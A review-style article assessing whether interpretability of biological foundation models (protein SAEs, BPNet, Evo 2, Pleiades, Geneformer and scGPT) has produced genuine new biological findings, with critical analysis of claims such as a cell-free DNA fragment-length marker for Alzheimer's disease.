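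Checks of this kind are necessary because a feature's description can be coherent but demonstrably false, as *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its study of a model that predicts protein structures. For example, a description may attribute a feature to a motif at one end of the chain when the feature is also active at the other end. A feature may also have no single correct description. Liu, Lei and colleagues report in *ProtSAE* that individual SAE features often mix several biological concepts. When a feature does, its activity outside the labelled proteins may just reflect a second concept.

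*RumiFold* (November 2026) gives the most informative breakdown of what the features detect. The paper is about a language model that folds proteins and answers questions about their function, and it includes SAEs of the same size as Biohub's. When the researchers replaced the protein information that the model reads with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's answers barely got worse (F1 fell from 0.781 to 0.774 on 300 proteins), so the features together contain nearly everything the model uses for this task. Most of the labelled features detect a family or domain and are active at a few positions in each member. Only about one in a hundred is specific to a kind of position, such as the histidines that bind the molecule ubiquinone (F1 of 0.96) or the cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75).

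This breakdown is discouraging for the search for new motifs. Suppose an unlabelled feature is active at the same three positions in every member of a family. Those positions might form an undiscovered binding site, or they might be the three that best distinguish the family from others. The labelled features suggest that the second explanation is usually more likely.

Biohub makes a larger claim for its ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion protein sequences arranged by what ESMC has learned. It says the atlas reveals connections "that existing databases have not captured", including evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. A connection's absence from the databases is a reasonable first sign that it is new. But two proteins can be close together in the model because they have similar functions, so common ancestry needs separate evidence. In *Behind the Model*,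 an interview with the software company Benchling, Biohub's Sal Candido suggests that an AI agent could also read the feature descriptions and form hypotheses about proteins that nobody has studied. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to microbial enzymes of unknown function in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, using the features as a signature of what each enzyme does.

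### Laboratory tests

Biohub's researchers used the model to design small proteins that would bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory experiments, between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound, depending on the target. These results are good evidence that the model has learned a lot about how proteins bind, but the experiments did not test any feature's description.

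Nobody appears to have done a lab test of a motif proposed from an unlabelled feature of a protein model, so no new motif has been confirmed this way. The closest examples may be in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a 2026 study of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The models' features recovered amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies and also pointed to some "previously uncharacterized" ones. The researchers had to interpret the features by hand, and they call the new amino acids candidates.

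Testing these candidates would not be very difficult by the standards of the field. A laboratory could replace each candidate amino acid and measure the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds, then do the same at positions that are equally well preserved by evolution but where the feature is inactive. For a proposed binding site, it would measure binding instead and check that the altered protein still folds, because a protein that doesn't fold loses all its functions. The comparison positions are essential because changing a well-preserved amino acid often does damage, so without them a successful experiment might only confirm what an ordinary sequence comparison would have predicted.

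## What have models of DNA revealed about the genome?

No laboratory seems to have confirmed a new motif found in a protein model, but one group of researchers used living cells to test a finding about DNA from their network, BPNet. BPNet was trained only to predict where four proteins attach to the DNA of mouse stem cells. Evo 2, a much larger model, was trained on the genomes of all kinds of organisms. Researchers have found many features in it, but no new rule of biology so far.

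### How BPNet predicts where proteins bind

DNA carries a sequence built from four chemical bases: A, C, G and T. Some stretches encode proteins, and others control when a gene is active. This control works through proteins called *transcription factors*, which attach to short DNA patterns, or motifs. Biologists knew many motifs but knew much less about how their order and spacing affect binding.

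In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4. They used a method called ChIP-nexus to map where each one binds to DNA. In this method, an enzyme digests the DNA from one end until it reaches the bound protein. They then trained a model, BPNet, to take 1,000 bases of DNA and predict how often the enzyme stops at each base. During training, they also gave BPNet the signal from a control experiment so that it would not learn quirks of the method.

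On chromosomes held out of training, BPNet predicted the positions of the peaks about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a stretch of DNA, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeat experiments. The total may also depend on factors missing from the network's input, such as how tightly the cell packs its DNA.

To find out which bases mattered, the team used an attribution method called DeepLIFT. It compares the network's output for a stretch of DNA, f(x), with its output for a blank input, f(r), and divides the difference among the bases:

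f(x) − f(r) = Σ c_i

Here c_i is the contribution of base i. If the output is 9 for the real DNA and 1 for the blank input, the contributions add up to 8. Gradients suit DNA less well, because a base can't be partway between A and G. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one source of noise in gradient-based maps of DNA.

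High-scoring bases tend to occur in short runs. Another program, TF-MoDISco, lines up similar runs, sorts them into clusters and averages the scores within each cluster. The resulting motif shows how much each base matters to the prediction, not just how often it occurs.

This procedure gave 51 motifs, 18 of them unusually long. Most of the long ones came from retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. These copies carry the same motifs at the same distances because they share an ancestor, whether or not the distance has a function. One group of these elements accounted for 83% of the most frequent distances between motifs, so counting distances alone would mostly have found old copies.

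### A rule about spacing

On both sides of the Nanog motif, A and T bases contributed to the prediction at regular intervals of about 10.5 bases. That is roughly one full turn of the double helix, so sites this far apart are on the same side of the DNA. These A and T bases were not especially common, so a standard program that looks for overrepresented sequences would have missed them.

The team then used BPNet to simulate laboratory experiments. They placed a motif in random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted peak, h_A. After adding a second motif at a chosen distance, they recorded the new height, h_AB. A ratio h_AB / h_A of 1.5 would mean that the second motif increases binding by half.

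For Nanog, the ratio rose and fell about once per turn of the helix as the second motif moved away, and the effect was strongest within 35 bases. A nearby Sox2 motif also increased the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif had no effect on the predicted binding of Sox2.

These results describe BPNet, so the team looked for the same pattern in the genome. The distances between Nanog motifs clustered around multiples of 10.5 bases, and Nanog bound more strongly, on average, at those distances. This check is partly circular because the team had used BPNet's scores to decide which motifs to count, and a network that favours a certain spacing will give higher scores to motifs that have it.

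*MEPP*, a statistical method published in 2022, avoids this problem. Its developers took Nanog motifs from across the mouse genome, not selected by BPNet's scores, and measured how the position of nearby Sox2 motifs related to Nanog binding. They found a period of about 10 bases. The pattern was harder to see when they only counted motifs, which may be why people had missed it. As with the knots, simpler statistics could find the pattern, at least after a network had indicated that it existed.

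### Editing the DNA of living cells

For the experiment, Avsec and colleagues chose a stretch of mouse DNA that contained a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 bases apart and showed periodic Nanog binding. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in the Sox2 motif in some cells and two bases in the Nanog motif in others. They grew three separate cell lines for each edit and measured binding again.

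Breaking the Sox2 motif removed the Sox2 peak and reduced Nanog binding throughout the stretch. Breaking the Nanog motif removed the Nanog peak and weakened Nanog binding nearby, but left Sox2 binding unchanged. BPNet had predicted all of these changes.

The edits directly test the claim that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but not the reverse, although only at one place in the genome. They are a much weaker test of the spacing rule, because the team destroyed motifs and never changed the distance between them. A direct test would insert five bases between two neighbouring Nanog motifs in some cells, putting the motifs on opposite sides of the helix, and ten or eleven bases in other cells, returning them to the same side. If the rule is right, the five-base insertion should reduce binding much more than the longer one.

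Parts of the finding were already known. Biologists had long suspected that helical spacing matters for gene control. They knew that certain repressor proteins cooperate in this way and that Nanog and Sox2 physically interact, but they did not agree on Nanog's motif. *A Biophysical Model for Analysis of Transcription Factor Interaction* (2009) notes that the versions in earlier studies did not resemble each other. The new claims were that Nanog's binding follows the turns of the helix, that the binding of the other three proteins does not, and that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but not the reverse.

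The cause is not yet known. Nanog proteins on the same side of the helix may touch and stabilize each other, or Nanog may bind more readily to the exposed side of DNA wrapped around the cell's packing proteins.

### What Evo 2's features match

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 to predict the next base in a DNA sequence rather than binding measurements. The DNA came from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and the largest version was trained on 9.3 trillion bases. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, led the project and released the model in February 2025.

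The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the institute on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the smaller version, which has 7 billion weights. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the researchers chose layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most biologically interesting. To find features, they picked a known concept, such as a type of gene, and searched for features that were more active in DNA containing it than in other DNA, a method that will mostly find features for concepts biologists already know.

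Most of the results are rediscoveries of known biology. In animals and plants, the coding parts of a gene, called *exons*, alternate with *introns*, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. Evo 2 has features for coding regions, for introns, and for the first and last base of an exon. The feature for coding regions is active in bacteria as well as in humans. Other features mark DNA that encodes a helix or a sheet in the folded protein, although Evo 2 was not trained on protein structures. Another is active just after a frameshift, a mutation that adds or removes bases and so changes how the rest of the gene is read.

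Studies of other DNA models have had similar results. For example, *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* (2025) matches hundreds of patterns from the model Borzoi to known binding motifs.

Some findings are new annotations of particular genomes. Brixi and colleagues used the exon and intron features to mark genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This shows that the features carry over to an unfamiliar genome, but biologists could have found most of these genes by comparing the mammoth's genome with those of elephants.

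An unexpected SAE feature can reveal contaminated data rather than new biology. *Decode-gLM* (2025) describes a feature in another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer, that responds to a regulatory sequence from a human virus, even though the developers had excluded viral genomes from training. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases.

None of the Evo 2 features amounts to a new biological principle, and the researchers didn't say that any did. They wrote in the preprint that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features", and more cautiously in the abstract of the *Nature* paper (Brixi and colleagues, 2026) that it "learns representations associated with biological features". They suggested that the features could help people search for unexplored biological systems, and Goodfire hoped to reveal new mechanisms. Goodfire's later page, *Uncharted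 discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, describes a blood marker for Alzheimer's disease, rather than anything in Evo 2, as the first major natural-science finding from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

### The feature for viral DNA

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, sometimes insert their DNA into their host's genome. The inserted DNA is called a *prophage*. The most closely studied Evo 2 feature, feature 19746, is active on known prophages in the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

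The feature is also active in CRISPR arrays, part of the bacterial defence system from which the gene-editing tool comes. In these arrays, bacteria store short pieces of phage DNA, called *spacers*, between copies of a repeated sequence. To test whether the feature was only responding to phage sequences that Evo 2 had memorised, the researchers scrambled the spacers so that they no longer matched any phage. The feature stayed active. It was also active just after the last repeat in the array.

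Evo 2 therefore seems to have learned that the DNA next to such repeats tends to come from phages, a fact biologists worked out in the 2000s. The test is good evidence against memorisation for spacers, but on prophages elsewhere in the genome the feature may still depend on familiar phage genes. In these arrays, the feature marks where one would expect viral DNA. The label "viral DNA" is therefore not quite right, because a scrambled spacer isn't viral.

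The feature was also active in some regions that geNomad, a standard tool for finding viral DNA, had not labelled as phage. These regions contained genes associated with prophages, so they may be prophages that geNomad missed, but other kinds of mobile DNA can look very similar.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity and about 0.79 for geNomad. The feature therefore does detect prophages across a fairly wide range of genomes, but less accurately than the other two methods.

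The team also examined 305 regions that at least two of their DNA-model scans had flagged but the reference data did not list. They reviewed each region by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of phage DNA or were probably something else. These results suggest how often an unlisted region turns out to be a missed prophage, although the candidates did not come from feature 19746 alone.

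### Explaining disease variants

The most ambitious follow-up so far concerns human disease. Genetic tests often find variants, which are differences from the usual DNA sequence, whose effects are unknown. The public database ClinVar lists 4.2 million variants, and about 2 million of them have uncertain significance. In 2026, Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic released predictions and explanations, based on Evo 2, for all 4.2 million. Goodfire disclosed when it announced the collaboration that the clinic has a financial interest in the technology.

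Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes two kinds of probe. The first predicts whether a variant causes disease and reached an AUROC of 0.997 on more than 830,000 ClinVar variants. Part of this task is easy, because variants that cut a protein short are usually harmful and those that leave it unchanged are usually harmless. The preprint, *EVEE*, reports that the probe also did well within the different types of variant and that it generalized to laboratory measurements of mutations in four disease genes. The laboratory results are the better evidence because they do not depend on ClinVar's labels.

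Each probe of the second kind predicts a known property, such as whether a position is a *splice site*, where the cell cuts out an intron. The researchers run the probe on the normal DNA and on the variant and compare the results. If the probability of a splice site fell from 0.95 to 0.10, for instance, the variant would probably disrupt the cutting. A language model then turns all these differences into a written explanation.

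Another language model rated these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on 154 well-documented variants, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2's information. This suggests the method can recover mechanisms experts have already described. Goodfire acknowledges that the explanations for variants of uncertain significance are hypotheses that still need experiments. A correct explanation would be new information about that variant but would not reveal a new kind of mechanism, because the probes cover only known kinds.

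### Why the narrow model led to an experiment first

BPNet predicts the result of a particular experiment, so researchers can test any pattern they find in it by editing the DNA, repeating the experiment and comparing the results. Avsec and colleagues had produced the binding data themselves, so they could do this in the same project. A feature in Evo 2 helps to predict the next base, and a base can be predictable because it does something useful, because related species inherited it, or because the sequence is repetitive. Researchers have to work out which of these applies before they have anything to test.

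Regulatory DNA is also hard to learn by predicting every base. Nagai and colleagues point out that many different sequences can have the same regulatory effect, and that the few bases that matter lie among many that don't. Most of the training is therefore on bases that don't matter. Evolution constrains protein sequences much more tightly, which helps explain why this kind of training has worked better on proteins. *Hidden State Genomics* (2026) found features inside Nucleotide Transformer that fit local sequence patterns better than long-range gene regulation, which provides some support for this account.

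A narrow model can reveal only what its experiment measures. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) describes two networks trained on data from mouse stem cells, one on protein binding and the other on how open the DNA was. The binding network recovered the motifs of all five proteins studied. The other network recovered all but Nanog's, so a team that had measured only openness would not have found the spacing rule.

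## Did a model's features reveal a new blood marker for Alzheimer's disease?

In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain diseases, reported that the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood can help detect Alzheimer's disease. They got the idea by examining a model that Prima Mente had trained. Goodfire calls the result the first major natural-science finding from a foundation model. The main evidence is a test on 25 people. At least one other group had already compared these fragments in Alzheimer's patients and healthy people.

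### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release some of their DNA into the blood in short pieces, called *cell-free DNA*. Inside the cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, and enzymes mostly cut it between the spools. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs wrap around the core of each spool and another 20 or so lie next to it, so the most common fragment length is about 167 base pairs. The fragments also carry methyl groups, small chemical tags whose positions differ between cell types and can help identify the tissue a fragment came from.

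Prima Mente trained its 7-billion-weight model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, where each token is either a base or a methyl group. Pleiades doesn't diagnose anyone by itself, so the company added a second network to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes this network. The researchers trained it on DNA fragments in blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The researchers kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the relevant cell types. Pleiades turns each fragment into a list of numbers. The second network combines these lists into one per region, then combines the regional lists into one per person, which it uses to predict the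 diagnosis.

### How the features pointed to length

Goodfire's researchers first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately predicted a DNA fragment's length and methylation, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Guo and colleagues found that gradients show what a model relies on much better than probes do, so this is reasonable evidence that the classifier uses something close to length. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* that fragments with less methylation are generally shorter. A feature that correlates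 with length may therefore also carry some information about methylation.

Goodfire also found that the model's representations form a U-shaped curve as fragments get longer, with distinctive features at 147 and 167 base pairs. The write-up describes these features inconsistently. One passage puts the least curvature near 167, and another puts a peak there. The most common fragment length in blood is 167 base pairs, so representing it precisely would help a model predict cell-free DNA whether or not that length is related to Alzheimer's.

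### Eleven variables out of 2,478

The researchers then built a logistic regression that uses fragment lengths without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of fragments in a certain size range, for each of 354 regions:

7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate variables.

For each measure, they replaced a person's values with ranks across the regions. If a person's fragments average 160, 165 and 170 base pairs in three regions, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3. A laboratory method that shortens every fragment by five base pairs doesn't change those ranks. Ranking therefore protects against some differences between laboratories, but it also means the regression can detect only that a patient's fragments are unusually short or long in some regions compared with others, not that they are shorter everywhere.

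The researchers drew 100 random samples from the training patients and controls and kept the 11 variables that were selected in at least 90 of them. Many of these measure the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. Repeated sampling helps remove variables that depend on one or two unusual people. But every sample comes from the same 81 people, so it can't remove a difference between patients and controls that arose across the whole group by chance or from how staff handled the blood.

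The idea to look at length came from Pleiades, which also helped to set the size ranges. Those ranges matched what biologists already knew about nucleosomes. The eleven variables came from ordinary statistical analysis of the patients' data.

### What can a test on 25 people show?

The test group came from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the first in age and in how doctors diagnosed the disease. Goodfire used the same selection process on two other kinds of measurement, methylation and estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

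| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the score. If the group had 12 patients and 13 controls, for example, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs to rank, and each patient would be in 13 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or 0.08. That is more than the gain from 0.78 to 0.84, so the test can't show that the other measurements add anything to fragment length.

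The interval for fragment length lies entirely above 0.5, which is fair evidence that the regression does better than guessing. Goodfire also says that fragment length generalises better than the other measurements, and the evidence for this is weaker. The gap between length and methylation is 0.23. The widths of the two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13, so if the errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

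√(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16

and its 95% interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.55. That includes zero, so methylation could be just as good. The errors are probably not fully independent, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people, and this could narrow the interval. By the same rough calculation, it would exclude zero only if the errors had a correlation of about 0.5 or more. Goodfire gives an interval for each classifier but none for the gap. With 250 people instead of 25, a gap of this size would be clear.

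Even if the gap is real, the difference in age between the cohorts might explain it. Methylation changes with age, so this difference may have hurt the methylation classifier more.

Goodfire also tried the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), and suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That is possible, but a classifier that fails on samples from a new source would get the same score. A better test would use blood from people with each disease, collected and processed in the same way by the same laboratory.

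### Had anyone looked at fragment length before?

Cancer researchers had already studied the length of DNA fragments in blood. Liu, Li and colleagues trace the field to a 2012 patent based on the shorter fragments in cancer patients' blood, and it has since grown large enough for a long review, *Cell-free DNA fragmentomics in cancer* (2025). Goodfire cites some of this work and claims novelty only for Alzheimer's. It says nobody had systematically explored the method for that disease, and that the existing literature had not linked the disease to fragment length.

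But a 2020 conference abstract is titled *Liquid biopsy shows differences in cfDNA fragmentation pattern between AD patients and controls*. According to the 2025 review, it found that Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but significantly less of it at the main peak near 166 base pairs and at another near 500. The abstract isn't among the 17 works Goodfire cites. It was a small exploratory result, so "systematically" may still be accurate, but the class of marker was not new to Alzheimer's research.

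Some of the same researchers later compared 35 patients with 35 controls (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*). They reported a median length of 167 base pairs in patients and 165 in controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because the regression ignores overall length and compares regions, but it suggests that any effect is too subtle to show up in a simple average.

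Others had also come close. A US project that began in 2019 planned to sequence cell-free DNA from Alzheimer's patients and look for nucleosome patterns, according to its grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding. The poster *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Heuer, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, with healthy controls. It used 192 samples from two cohorts and no foundation model. After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, the patients had shorter fragments in both cohorts, though the difference was clear in the first (p < 0.001) and only just significant in the second (p = 0.047).

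A researcher could have tried fragment length without Pleiades, and some did. Goodfire responds that the model helped to decide what to try first. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because recent work on Alzheimer's had emphasised it, but after seeing the features, they turned to fragment length instead. They call this "hypothesis triage".

That description is fair, but there were few options for the model to rank. A DNA fragment has a sequence, a length, a methylation pattern and a place in the genome, and a statistician could test each of these. Goodfire did something similar when it put three kinds of measurement through the same process. Triage would have been much more useful at the next stage, which had 2,478 candidates, but the researchers relied on repeated sampling there.

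### Could something other than the disease explain it?

Fragment lengths depend on how people collect and store blood. Liu, Li and colleagues list several factors, including the type of tube, the delay before a laboratory separates the plasma, freezing and thawing, and the sequencing method. In some tubes, a long delay lets white blood cells add their own DNA to the sample. Eating also affects fragment lengths. In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within half an hour of a meal, and the trend had reversed by two hours.

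Macías and colleagues found that long pieces of DNA that should not have been in the samples made up 55% of the DNA from patients and 42% of the DNA from controls. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but samples with more of this long DNA had higher methylation readings (a correlation of 0.45). Standard ways of measuring the amount of DNA would have missed the contamination. The team adjusted all its later analyses for it.

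Goodfire's ranking step removes only effects that are equal in every region. Extra DNA from white blood cells would probably affect some regions more than others, because Prima Mente chose regions where cell types differ. If, for instance, patients gave blood at a busy clinic and controls gave it at a research centre, the regression could learn the difference between the two places. Success in a second cohort makes this less likely, unless patients and controls in that cohort differed in the same way.

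General ill health is another possible confounder. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (2026), Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues examined 1,576 people and found changes in fragmentation across a range of conditions. A model based on these changes also predicted how long people would survive. Alzheimer's patients often have other illnesses, so a study needs to match patients and controls on these as well as on age and sex.

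Goodfire acknowledges most of these limitations. The study calls itself an "early proof-of-concept", says that fragment length may reflect confounders rather than the disease, and leaves the biological mechanism to future experiments. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Goodfire's account for potential customers, says the results could lead to clinical uses "if validated". The page that calls this the first major finding omits that condition and says the classifier was validated on an independent cohort and outperformed earlier kinds of marker. "First" may be right if it refers only to foundation models, which excludes BPNet and the network for knots, but "major" is hard to justify with 25 people.

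### Larger studies

Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way and that a publication would follow. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and no outside group appears to have tested the eleven variables or published a detailed criticism of them. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, mentions work on cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's.

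The best support for the general idea comes from a project that did not use Pleiades. An undated entry in a European data archive, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, reports that an analysis of fragmentation detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people. It gives no AUROC, and the analysis covered more than fragment length, including where in the genome the fragments came from. The entry probably describes an earlier stage of the work by Adleff and colleagues, because the groups used to predict survival are almost identical in size (570 and 231 people in one, 571 and 231 in the other). The abstract of the published paper reports a classifier for liver disease and does not mention detecting Alzheimer's. The reason for the change is unclear, so the entry is only weak support.

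A marker based on fragment length would also have to compete with existing blood tests. By October 2026, the FDA had cleared four that detect changes associated with Alzheimer's, according to National Geographic's *What Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Can’t Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026). The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% "success rate" in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when combined with protein markers such as pTau-217, which one of the cleared tests measures. GEN doesn't give a figure for the proteins alone, so readers can't tell how much the DNA added.

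## Does attention in single-cell models show which genes control which?

Some researchers have hoped to learn which genes control which from the attention weights of single-cell models. The most thorough test so far found that these weights match known links better than chance. But once simple statistics about each gene were taken into account, the weights did not help predict what happens when a gene is turned down.

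### How a cell becomes a list of genes

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies from each gene in thousands of separate cells, which gives a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. A *gene regulatory network* is a map that links each transcription factor to the genes whose activity it raises or lowers.

Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology*, trained the first version of Geneformer on about 27 million human cells. Geneformer's input for each cell is a list of genes ranked by their activity relative to their typical level, without the counts. If a cell has 50 RNA copies from a gene that typically has 100, and 6 from a transcription factor's gene that typically has 2, the ratios are 0.5 and 3, so the transcription factor's gene ranks higher. During training, 15%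 of the genes in each list are hidden, and the model learns to name them.

scGPT keeps the amounts. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *scGPT*, trained it on 33 million cells from 441 studies. Each gene enters as a code for its identity combined with a value for its activity, and the model learns to predict the activity of some genes from that of others.

Both models are transformers, and each of their layers contains several *attention heads*, each with its own attention weights. For a cell with 2,000 active genes, one head produces 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million weights, one for every ordered pair of genes. Researchers average these weights over many cells, and often over heads, then take the pairs with the largest averages as proposed regulatory links.

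### What the models' builders claimed

Theodoris and colleagues found that, in cells from the lining of the aorta, 20% of Geneformer's 24 heads gave significantly more weight to transcription factors than to other genes. Some heads also gave more weight to the central genes of a network that depends on NOTCH1, a gene involved in heart valve disease. The team had mapped that network in earlier experiments. They concluded that training had encoded the network's hierarchy in the attention weights.

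These results concern kinds of genes, not links between individual genes, and they may have a simpler explanation. The heads that attended more to central genes also attended more to whichever genes came first in each cell's list, and Geneformer's ranking tends to move transcription factors towards the front. A head that had only learned to attend to the front of the list could therefore show much the same pattern.

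Cui and colleagues compared scGPT's attention weights in leukaemia cells before and after an experiment repressed a transcription factor, and listed the genes the factor seemed to influence most. All of the top 20 genes for the factor DDIT3, and 19 of the top 20 for BHLHE40, were targets in ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments that map where proteins attach to DNA.

How impressive this is depends on how many genes the database lists for each factor. If it listed 30% of the candidates, 20 out of 20 would be almost impossible by chance. If it listed 90%, 20 randomly chosen genes would all be listed about 12% of the time. A protein can also attach to DNA near a gene without changing the gene's activity.

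The scGPT team also grouped genes by how similarly the model represented them, and compared the groups with known pathways in the Reactome database. scGPT's groups and groups based on ordinary co-expression matched the same 15 pathways. scGPT's groups matched another 22, 14 of them related to immunity. The immune pathways make sense because the data came from immune cells, but all the pathways were already known, and the analysis did not use attention.

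Researchers still commonly use attention to infer which genes regulate which. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, a 2026 review, describes both models as using their attention matrices to infer regulatory relationships.

### Why co-expression is not regulation

Two genes are co-expressed if their activity tends to rise and fall together. Suppose a regulator R drives genes A and B, which have no effect on each other, and R's activity has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them. If nothing else links A and B, their correlation is

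0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Silencing gene A in a laboratory would not change gene B. But B can help a model fill in A, so training rewards the model for using B.

If R's activity were measured perfectly, one could hold it constant and the correlation between A and B would vanish. But sequencing measures R's RNA, which may be a poor guide to how active the protein is. If the measurement has a correlation of only 0.5 with R's true activity, its correlation with A and with B falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The false link between A and B (0.64) now looks stronger than either true link. Holding the measured value constant barely helps:

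(0.64 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

*Genes Are Not Words*, by Hacohen, Bingham and colleagues, reports that single-cell models do take this shortcut, filling in hidden genes from closely correlated partners instead of working out the overall state of the cell. Hiding correlated genes together, the paper's remedy, improved the labelling of rare cell types and predictions of which genes are sensitive to changes in copy number, but neither result shows that the model learned which gene controls which.

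### Does attention predict the effects of turning a gene down?

The most detailed test of attention is *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* by Kendiukhov (2026), a researcher at the University of Tübingen. It comprises 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests on Geneformer and scGPT. It tests whether gene pairs with high attention match known regulatory links and, separately, whether attention predicts which genes change when an experiment turns another gene down.

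Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer's attention predicts which genes change when another gene is turned down. The data covered more than 640,000 leukaemia cells in which a laboratory had turned down 2,024 genes, one per cell. For each of 280 of these genes, the test ranked the other genes by how strongly attention linked them to it. The AUROC for picking out the genes that changed was 0.704, compared with 0.703 for plain correlation.

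Three simple statistics did much better: a gene's average activity, how much its activity varies, and how often sequencing detects none of its RNA. Each alone had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.88, and variance had the highest. Variance produces the same ranking whichever gene the laboratory turned down, so it can't contain information about which genes control which. Variance works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, or vary enough that a change is easy to detect.

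Kendiukhov tested whether attention added anything to these statistics by combining them in a logistic regression covering 559,720 gene pairs. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004 and adding correlation changed it by −0.002, so neither helped.

The result was similar in cells from the retina's pigment layer. Variance alone reached an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.747 for attention and 0.658 for correlation. Adding attention to the simple statistics raised the AUROC by only 0.0001. In experiments that turned genes up instead of down, attention did worse than correlation.

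The test can detect links between genes in simulated data. When Kendiukhov simulated cells with a known network of 300 genes, the scores for individual pairs raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. However, the simulation gave every gene the same variance, which made variance, the best simple statistic, useless for prediction. In real data, variance already predicts so much that a weak link is harder to detect, so the test may still have missed a real signal.

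The experiments are also an imperfect measure of regulation. Turning down one gene can change hundreds of others through intermediate steps, and a gene under direct control may barely respond because the cell compensates. The results are therefore strong evidence against using attention to predict what happens when a gene is turned down, but weaker evidence that attention contains no regulatory information.

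### Do the supposed regulatory heads matter?

The version of Geneformer in these tests has 324 attention heads, 18 in each of its 18 layers. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well each one matched known regulatory links, then silenced the highest-ranked ones. Silencing the top 20 lowered the AUROC for predicting changes from 0.704 to 0.703, and silencing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701. Neither drop was significant. Silencing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposed regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

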